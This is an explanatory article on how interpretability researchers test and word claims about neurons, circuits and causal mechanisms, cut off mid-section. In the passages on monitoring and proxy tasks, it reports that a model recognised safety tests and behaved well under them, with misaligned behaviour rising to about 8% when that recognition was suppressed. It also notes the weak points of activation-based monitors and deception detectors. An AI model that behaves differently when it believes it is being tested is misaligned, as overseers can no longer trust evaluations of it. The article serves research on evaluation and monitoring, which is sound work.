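# Overclaiming in interpretability research: how to test and report claims about single neurons and planning

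## What interpretability researchers measure, and what overclaiming means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model is a neural network, and nobody wrote the rules by which it picks its words. Developers design a training process that adjusts a huge set of numbers, and they mostly do not know why the resulting model works. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain how a network works by finding the parts that carry out a task and describing what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: people understand a network's decision-making when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

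Reports of interpretability research often make stronger claims than the experiments support. This is especially common with claims that a single neuron stands for a single recurring theme (a "motif neuron") and claims that a language model plans what it will write the way a person does. Judging either claim requires knowing what researchers measure, which is almost always a set of numbers and a change in those numbers.

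### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. After "The fishermen pushed the boat out to", the token "sea" will get a high score and "Tuesday" a low one. A sampling step turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The model writes even a whole poem this way, one token at a time, so it would be interesting to find that it had settled on a rhyme several words before producing it.

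Between the text and the scores lie the layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the standard description of a transformer, the usual design for language models. The model first converts each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position. An attention block adds information from other positions, so that "boat" can affect what happens at "to", and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. The running sum is the residual stream:

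rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector after layer i, aᵢ is what the attention block adds, and mᵢ is what the MLP adds. The model computes its scores from the vector after the last layer.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. A neuron is one hidden unit inside an MLP block, and it has a single activation at each position in the text. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes, a neuron affects the rest of the network by adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Someone who says what a neuron "stands for" may have looked only at the texts that make it active, or only at the vector it adds.

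"Feature" is a looser word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in the space of activations. If a passage is strongly about the sea and slightly about evening, its activation vector might be 0.8 times a "sea" direction plus 0.3 times an "evening" direction. A single neuron is one of very many possible directions. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and committed to none, and Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions "elusive" in 2025. In practice, a feature is a direction or learned unit that researchers treat as standing for something, whether or not it matches one neuron. The phrase "the model has a feature for the sea" therefore partly reflects the researchers' interpretation.

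### Polysemanticity and superposition

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron responded to only one thing. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that respond cleanly to curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats a well-known example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Elhage and colleagues judged that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. An early attempt to label neurons in bulk suggests the same. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

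The main explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided each feature is rarely active. Suppose a network must store two features, "sea" and "tax", in one number, h. It can set h to the strength of "sea" minus the strength of "tax", and a later step can read positive values as sea and negative values as tax. A passage with sea at 0.8 and no tax gives h = 0.8, which the later step reads correctly. A passage with sea at 0.8 and tax at 0.5 gives h = 0.3, which it reads as sea at 0.3 and no tax. Researchers call this kind of error interference. If each topic appears in one passage in a hundred, independently of the other, both appear together in only one in ten thousand, so the network can store both features in one number and rarely make this error.

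Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this in training. They generated artificial inputs with 20 features of decreasing importance and trained a network to compress them into five dimensions and then reconstruct all 20. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first in opposed pairs like sea and tax and later in more complex geometric arrangements. A purely linear version, without the step that sets negative values to zero, never stored more than five.

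It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition, because the feature directions may instead sit at an angle to the neurons, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Two features that lie diagonally across two neurons will each activate both neurons, even though each feature could have had its own. Researchers also disagree about the extent of the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls polysemanticity a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models, while Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

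### The basic tools, on a model that writes about the sea

A researcher studying a model that writes short descriptive passages might suspect that something in one of its middle layers is related to the sea.

The researcher might begin with a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. The researcher trains it on that layer's activations for a few thousand passages, each labeled "sea" or "not sea" by a person, and then measures its accuracy on passages kept aside. High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about the sea, or at least about something that goes along with it. If most of the sea passages are in the past tense, a probe for the past tense will score well too. As Sharkey and colleagues put it in a heading, probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

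To learn whether the output depends on a component, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation, they switch off a component, such as one neuron, and measure how the model's scores change on a set of prompts, for example how far "sea" falls relative to "field". Setting the activation to zero is simple, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the change in scores is weak evidence of what the neuron normally does. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a dataset.

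Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that are meant to differ in one respect, such as "The fishermen pushed the boat out to the" and "The farmers pushed the cart out to the". The researcher then copies the activation at one place in the farm run into the same place in the sea run and checks whether the output moves from "sea" towards "field". If it does, that place carries some of the difference between the two prompts. The choice of pair matters because patching can detect only what differs between the prompts, and these two differ in occupation as well as setting.

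Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. The direction is often a difference between averages, such as the average activation on passages about the sea minus the average on other passages. If the model is describing a kitchen and waves and gulls appear in the description, then adding that direction is enough to make it write about the sea. The experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the same direction when it writes about the sea without steering, or whether a shift of that size ever occurs naturally.

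Unlike these tools, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to have the sea in mind already. It is a separate model that learns from many unlabelled activations to reconstruct each one from a small number of active features, drawn from a dictionary that is usually much larger than the number of neurons. A transcoder also uses a small number of active features, but it learns to predict the output of a part of the network, such as an MLP block, from that part's input. The researcher then looks at the passages that activate each candidate feature most and names it. One feature might be active on storms at sea and another on harbours. The names are the researcher's interpretation, and the dictionary only approximates the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model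 predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions read well and grew more informative over training. But the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so a fluent description still needs checking by other means, as the team did in its case studies.

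The last item is a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out a task together. The researcher supplies a task, a set of prompts and a measure of success, and obtains a graph of the components and their influences on one another. Arora and colleagues judge such a graph by two scores. Suppose the model prefers "sea" to "field" by 5 points when intact and by 1 point when every component is ablated, a difference of 4 points. If ablating everything outside the circuit leaves a preference of 4.6 points, the circuit has preserved 3.6 of those 4 points, and its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves a preference of 1.4 points, the rest of the model has preserved 0.4 of the 4 points, and the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

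### Four ways to claim too much

Overclaiming is asserting more than the experiment can establish. This difference between the claim and its support, the claim-evidence gap, can exist even when the experiment is sound, the researcher is honest and the claim is true. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is highly active on passages about the sea and writes that "the model uses this neuron to think about the sea". That sentence goes beyond the evidence in four ways.

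The word "uses" turns a claim that information is *present* into a claim that it is *used*. The neuron's activity shows, as a successful probe would, that information about the sea can be read from it, but later layers may not use that information. Only an intervention such as ablation or patching can show that the output depends on it. The two claims therefore belong on different rungs of the causal ladder, which ranks claims by whether they rest on observation, intervention or counterfactuals.

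Suppose the researcher runs the ablation, and "sea" loses half of its lead over "field". This shows that the neuron is one cause of the output. Calling it "the sea neuron" implies that it is the only cause, although half of the lead remained without it. The completeness score detects this mistake in circuits. If most of the behaviour persists after the circuit is removed, something outside the circuit is producing it.

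The sentence also has no limits, so it extends a finding about the tested inputs to all inputs. This is particularly risky with polysemantic neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A researcher who looked only at travel writing could easily mistake it for a neuron about cities. Claims about circuits carry the same risk because, as Arora and colleagues note, both the components and the connections can change with the input. Researchers can avoid this error by adding a one-line scope statement that gives the models, inputs and components tested and the share of cases in which the finding held.

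Saying that a model "thinks" turns a claim about a mechanism into a claim about a human mental trait. Sharkey and colleagues give good reasons not to assume that models work the way people do, though they grant that the assumption is tempting because the models' text so closely resembles human writing. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) arrived at a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. Similar output is therefore weak evidence of a similar process. Popular accounts freely describe models in human terms. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* credits the Claude model with handling complex reasoning "in ways that resemble human cognition", and Anthropic itself advertises research on "an emergent mental workspace in Claude that holds internal thoughts". Specialists are not consistent either.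 Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, puts quotation marks around a model's "thinking" in one place and omits them in another. Such words can be useful shorthand for a measured mechanism, but they mislead when a reader takes them to include intention or awareness, which the experiment did not test.

Loose wording can do more harm now that people use interpretability tools to monitor deployed models. In December 2026, Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from mainly seeking a full account of how networks function towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that overseers may catch less by reading a model's output and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written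 reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on models' internal activity in production, though its interpretability team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On monitoring more generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. If a developer tests a monitor on a few hundred staged conversations and then announces that it "detects deception", people who rely on it may drop other checks in situations where nobody has tested it.

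## Choosing words that match the experiment

The right way to repair the sentence "the model uses this neuron to think about the sea" depends on the experiment behind it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the wording with a method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when data can support a claim about cause and effect. The researcher names the quantity that the experiment measured, works out what kind of question that quantity answers, lists the explanations that the experiment did not rule out, and only then picks a verb.

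### Pearl's ladder, with refusal as the example

The rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Let x be the prompt, h the model's activations at one layer, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

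A question of association asks whether two things go together in runs that nobody has tampered with. The researcher records h and y for many prompts and checks whether knowing h helps to predict y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Suppose the model refuses 30% of all prompts but 90% of those on which a direction is strongly active. The researcher can then write that refusal is decodable from this layer. "The model represents refusal here" and "this layer computes refusal" both claim more than this result supports. As with the sea probe, the direction may track something that merely accompanies refusal, such as violent vocabulary.

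A question of intervention asks what happens when the researcher changes h from outside. The expression do(h := h′) means replacing the activations with chosen values h′ and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The researcher then compares two averages over a set of prompts, where E stands for the average:

E[p(y | do(h := h′), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

If editing a layer lowers the refusal rate from 30% to 5%, a paper can fairly report that editing this layer changes refusal on these prompts. The result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit would have the same effect on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal). An average rate can also miss changes in individual responses. If an edit turns 20 refusals into compliance and 20 cases of compliance into refusals, the rate stays the same.

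A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened. On a particular prompt x₀, the model gave harmful help. Would it have refused if the activations had been h′? In symbols, the question is whether y[h := h′](x₀) = 1. Claims that a component was needed have the same form. To say that the model needed component S for its output on x₀ is to say that the output would have been different without it:

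y[hₛ := 0](x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

A positive answer supports a statement about that run, and extending it to other prompts takes further evidence.

In Pearl's method for counterfactuals, the researcher infers from the observed run whatever else determined the outcome, makes the change, and works out the result with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second of these steps, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. This seems too strict for the narrowest claims, because a language model is a program, and a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one changed activation. Claims about concepts are harder to test. For "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused", the researcher must know which activations amount to recognising harm and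 which ones should stay as they were, and can't learn this by rerunning the prompt. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

### Explanations that the experiment cannot tell apart

Even when an experiment is on the right rung, its results can fit several explanations. An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate after a stated edit. It is *identifiable* when the evidence fixes its value. Often the evidence only narrows the explanations to an *equivalence class*, a set that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

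*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one node is 1. X could stand for "the request is harmful" and Y for "the model refuses". With B switched off, A still gives the right output for every input, so A is a perfectly faithful circuit. B alone and the pair together also pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Two teams could therefore each publish "the refusal circuit" with a perfect faithfulness score, one reporting only A and the other only B.

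Changing one node at a time distinguishes the candidate circuits. When X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B. If A were the whole circuit, the output would be 0. Setting only B to 0 also leaves the output at 1, so B isn't the whole circuit either. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. "Needed for" is hard to establish here because ablating either node alone changes nothing, while ablating both eliminates refusal.

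Trained networks are ambiguous in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour with no error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. One much-studied task for language models is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews research showing that different prompt templates for this one task lead to systematically different circuits.

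A large effect from ablation doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but far less consistent within each task.

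Researchers who find more than one faithful circuit can report how much the circuits overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 20 of them shared, have an overlap of 20/180, or about 0.11. A researcher who has looked for only one circuit can still call it "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

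### From method to verb

The table applies these distinctions to the usual experiments, again with refusal as the behaviour.

| Experiment | Wording it supports | Common overstatement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Refusal is decodable from layer 12" | "Layer 12 encodes refusal" | Whether later layers use the information |
| Recording when a feature is active | "This feature is active on refusals in our prompts" | "This feature represents refusal" | Whether it follows something that accompanies refusal |
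| Ablation | "Refusals fall from 30% to 5% when we ablate these neurons" | "These neurons are necessary for refusal" | Whether the damage is specific, and whether other routes exist |
| Activation patching | "Refusal changes when we edit this layer in this way" | "This is the refusal circuit" | Whether other components would do the same |
| Steering | "Adding this direction makes refusals more frequent" | "This direction is the model's refusal variable" | Whether the direction mixes several concepts, and whether the model uses it unaided |
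| Rerunning one prompt without a component, everything else as stated | "This component is needed for the refusal on this prompt" | "Refusal depends on this component" | Whether the same holds on other prompts |

The easiest slip to correct is writing "the circuit" instead of "a circuit". Authors may only mean the circuit they found, but an outsider can reasonably conclude that there is no other.

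"Encodes" is harder, because even careful writers use it in two senses. Joshi and colleagues put it with "computes" and "stores" on the top rung in the codebook for their audit of published claims. Their checklist, however, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association, so an author could follow the checklist and still break the codebook's rule. It is safer to write "is decodable from" when the evidence is a probe, and to report any edit and its effect. The difference matters because, in 2021 work that Joshi and colleagues cite, the ease of reading a property from a model did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

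A claim that a feature "represents" something also depends on where the feature's label came from. Suppose a researcher calls a feature "honesty" because it is more active on honest answers than on dishonest ones. If the honest answers in the researcher's examples were also more formal, "formality" would fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the feature, its label and the set of examples together, and treating the label as a hypothesis until it has held up on other sets.

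Readers can infer little about the evidence even from the word "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word in interpretability research, and only the narrowest requires a causal claim. The other three cover any study of a model's internals, any work from one particular research community, and interpretability research as a whole.

Joshi and colleagues also single out two papers whose wording matched their evidence. One, on probes for monitoring deployed models, reported that "probes fail to generalise", which describes how a method performed. The other, on sparse autoencoders, referred to "features that mediate knowledge", which fits the intervention behind the claim. Neither phrase adds an account of what the model does internally.

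The checklist has seven items and is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a researcher has ablated the sea neuron on 400 prompts about coasts and wants to write that the model needs this neuron to write about the sea.

1. *What did the experiment measure?* The average change in the lead of "sea" over "field" when the neuron's activation is replaced with its mean.
2. *Which rung is the method on?* Intervention.
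3. *Which rung does the claim require?* Counterfactual, because of "needs".
4. *Is the method's rung at least as high?* No, so the researcher has to run a stronger test or weaken the sentence.
5. *Which alternatives remain?* Other neurons may contribute as much, or the neuron may respond to water in general.
6. *What did the researcher vary?* Only the wording of the prompts. The type of ablation should vary too. In one of the experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different verdicts on the same neurons.
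7. *Where does the claim apply?* To one model and to English prompts about coasts.

The researcher could then write: "On 400 English prompts about coasts, replacing this neuron's activation with its mean halved the lead of 'sea' over 'field'. We did not test whether other neurons have the same effect." With the model's name added, this is long for an abstract, but readers can tell what happened.

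### Two audits of published claims

To estimate how often wording goes beyond evidence, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, dated 2021 to 2026. Each claim received ratings for the highest rung its method could support and the rung its wording implied. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". Of the 185 claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, such as a probe result described with the word "encodes". Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the problem, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%.

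The raters were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main rating, while people set the definitions and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims from identical instructions, and an eighth rated most of them. The share they flagged ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 flagged only 41.9% in this second round. The seven models' agreement on which rung the wording implied was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. Fewer than half of the claims got the same verdict from all seven models on whether they were overstated.

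"Roughly half" is therefore a loose estimate. Even the most lenient model flagged about a third of the claims, but all the models used the same codebook, so their ratings can't show that its rules are right. The codebook put "encodes" on the top rung and counted "may encode" as "encodes". When the team reclassified 12 claims flagged only for a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. The team also didn't ask human readers what they took the sentences to mean, although the audit was meant to measure the risk of misreading. Joshi and colleagues say the result should not be used as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

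In *Position*, a separate paper with the same main title, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten interpretability papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, a patching experiment shows that a pathway normally produces a behaviour only if the patch did not activate a parallel pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover several areas of interpretability, and one person coded them. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part.

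Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened, but identification requires a reason to think that the change is evidence for this mechanism and not another. They cite a 2024 paper in which patching the direction thought to carry a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. In another case, about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This makes it hard to argue that either set of features contains the model's own basic units, however well it reconstructs the activations.

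In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their abstracts and publication details. Again they found no section on identification assumptions, but an abstract would not show such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about the papers' main text. The coders agreed only weakly about whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

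The full-text evidence thus comes from only ten hand-picked papers, coded by one person. Looking for a dedicated section is also a strict test, because a paper can discuss an assumption without giving it its own section. Lin and Liu criticise the 2023 paper on the indirect-object circuit for never considering that parallel pathways might exist, a concern they trace to a 2024 paper, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same 2023 paper as evidence that alternative pathways do exist.

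The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, since readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reason the experiment should reveal the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
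4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

The paper on the indirect-object circuit would have to state that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching activates no parallel circuit, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth item protects best against this because it requires a result or a prediction that could turn out wrong.

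### Does the wording matter if the method works?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. The team now measures progress mainly by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a harder goal. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction scores, but couldn't tell what the improvement meant. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

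Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers did not need a full account of the mechanism. If a method can repair a broken safety test, asking whether a paper should say "represents" or "is decodable from" may seem fussy.

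Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind accepts much of this. Its own example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and would do very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. It also notes that the vector in the Sonnet experiment may have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but says that researchers should check. The two explanations belong to the same equivalence class until an experiment separates them. Researchers could, for example, subtract the vector in conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If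 misbehaviour rises there too, subtracting the vector does more than suppress that suspicion.

The pragmatic side is right that theory offers limited help for now. Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability makes failures on new data predictable, but they leave it to future work to predict such failures in advance. The guarantees also depend on conditions that someone has to verify. One of their examples is a type of autoencoder that provably recovers a concept such as sentiment, but only if sentiment varies separately from topic in the training data. For a large language model, it will often be quicker to test the method on different data than to verify such conditions.

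Both sides would often run the same experiment. Google DeepMind counts a correct prediction about an intervention as success on a proxy task. Its example is the claim that a single direction mediates refusal, which predicts that ablating the direction will jailbreak the model. The two sides disagree mostly about what researchers must do before they offer an explanation. "Subtracting this vector raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8% in these tests" describes an intervention and its result, which may be enough for an engineer who needs a better test. "The model had behaved well because it recognised the tests" explains the result, and researchers have to rule out the confounder before writing it, however useful the vector is.

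## Testing the claim that one neuron stands for one theme

A researcher who finds a neuron that is active on passages about the sea may want to write "this is the neuron for the sea". That short sentence makes five claims, and a neuron can pass the test for one while failing the next:

1. *Recall.* The neuron fires on most passages about the sea.
2. *Precision.* Most of the passages on which it fires are about the sea.
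3. *Necessity.* Removing the neuron removes, or at least weakens, the model's writing about the sea.
4. *Sufficiency.* Driving the neuron to a high activation makes the model write about the sea.
5. *Uniqueness.* No other neuron or group of neurons does the same work.

It makes sense to run the tests in this order because the early ones take little work. Recall and precision need only recorded activations, which puts them on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The other three need interventions, and there is little point in intervening on a "sea neuron" if most of its activity has nothing to do with the sea.

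The researcher also has to choose the activation level above which the neuron counts as firing. Recall and precision both depend on this threshold.

### Precision when the theme is rare

A neuron that fires on 90% of sea passages and only 1% of other passages sounds like an excellent detector. Suppose that 1 passage in 1,000 is about the sea. Among 100,000 passages, 100 are about the sea, and the neuron fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 passages. Only 90 of its 1,089 firings, or about 8%, are on the theme:

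precision = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

A researcher can easily miss this by testing the neuron on equal numbers of sea passages and other passages. With 1,000 of each, the neuron fires on 900 sea passages and 10 others, so its precision appears to be 99%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This neuron's F1 is 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.15 on natural text.

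Raising the threshold can improve precision, but it can also make the neuron miss more passages on the theme. If the neuron then fires on 50 of the 100 sea passages and only 10 of the others, precision rises to 83%, but the neuron misses half the sea passages.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a probe that used a single neuron to pick out the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron had a sensible role that was broader than its label.

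The result also depends on the comparison passages. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to politics in general will pass the test. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass. For the sea neuron, the comparison set should include passages about rivers, ships in harbour museums and holidays by a lake, as well as ordinary text in its natural proportions.

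### What a gallery of top examples hides

Researchers often name a neuron by looking at the passages that activate it most. In the sea example, the 20 strongest activations could all come from sea passages even though 92% of the firings were on other subjects. The weaker activations still matter, because each one adds to the residual stream in proportion to its size. If the neuron's activation averages 5 on the sea passages and 1 on the others, the sea firings add up to 450 and the rest to 999, so more than two-thirds of its total output occurs on passages about other subjects.

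One neuron in a small model studied by Gurnee and colleagues fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens showed the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A name based only on those top examples would have been precise but badly incomplete.

The best-known warning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which compared the sentences that most activated the same neurons in four datasets. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone suggested a clear meaning,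 but across all four the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The study also included an easily copied control, in which annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), for 27 of 33 random directions in activation space (82%), and for 14% of the sets of random sentences. A coherent set of top examples is therefore evidence that nearby activations have similar meanings, but not that the neuron is a better unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

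Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two causes. BERT places similar sentences close together in its embedding space, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of that space, so the extreme sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some found patterns far more readily than others. Some apparent meanings were not illusions, since the team found directions along which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four datasets.

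In this study, a "neuron" is one coordinate of BERT's final summary of a sentence, not a hidden unit inside an MLP block. The exact percentages may not carry over to MLP neurons, but the precaution of sampling passages from the whole range of activations, in several datasets, and reading those that activate the neuron weakly still applies.

### Testing written explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that GPT-4's own scoring rated best. For each explanation, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted it and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text that made the neuron fire and checked whether that text fitted the explanation.

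The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and 50% of their firings were on words that fitted. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't fire on one mention of Thursday but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. For a detector, the 64% would usually be called recall and the 50% precision. The paper swaps the two names because it treats the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires.

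The high original scores came from a test too small to find such errors. GPT-4's score was based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose an explanation says "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on 2000. If 2001 appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

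Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons causally carried the named concept. For example, if a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change GPT-2 XL's answer to 2001. The team ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places. Changing neurons chosen by their explanations worked about as well as changing randomly chosen neurons on most tasks, and modestly better on numbers. Changing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked much better, but required hundreds of neurons. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

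This result concerns one older model and one way of writing explanations, and Goodfire and Anthropic published newer studies of neurons in 2026. Still, it shows that a neuron can have a plausible label and a high score but no detectable role in the behaviour the label suggests.

### Meanings that depend on the size of the activation

A neuron that fails the precision test may still be informative if different themes produce activations of different sizes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations for texts with known labels, such as news about sport, business or technology. For each label, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and in the most active neurons the curves for different labels often overlapped little. The team assigned each label a range:

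[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

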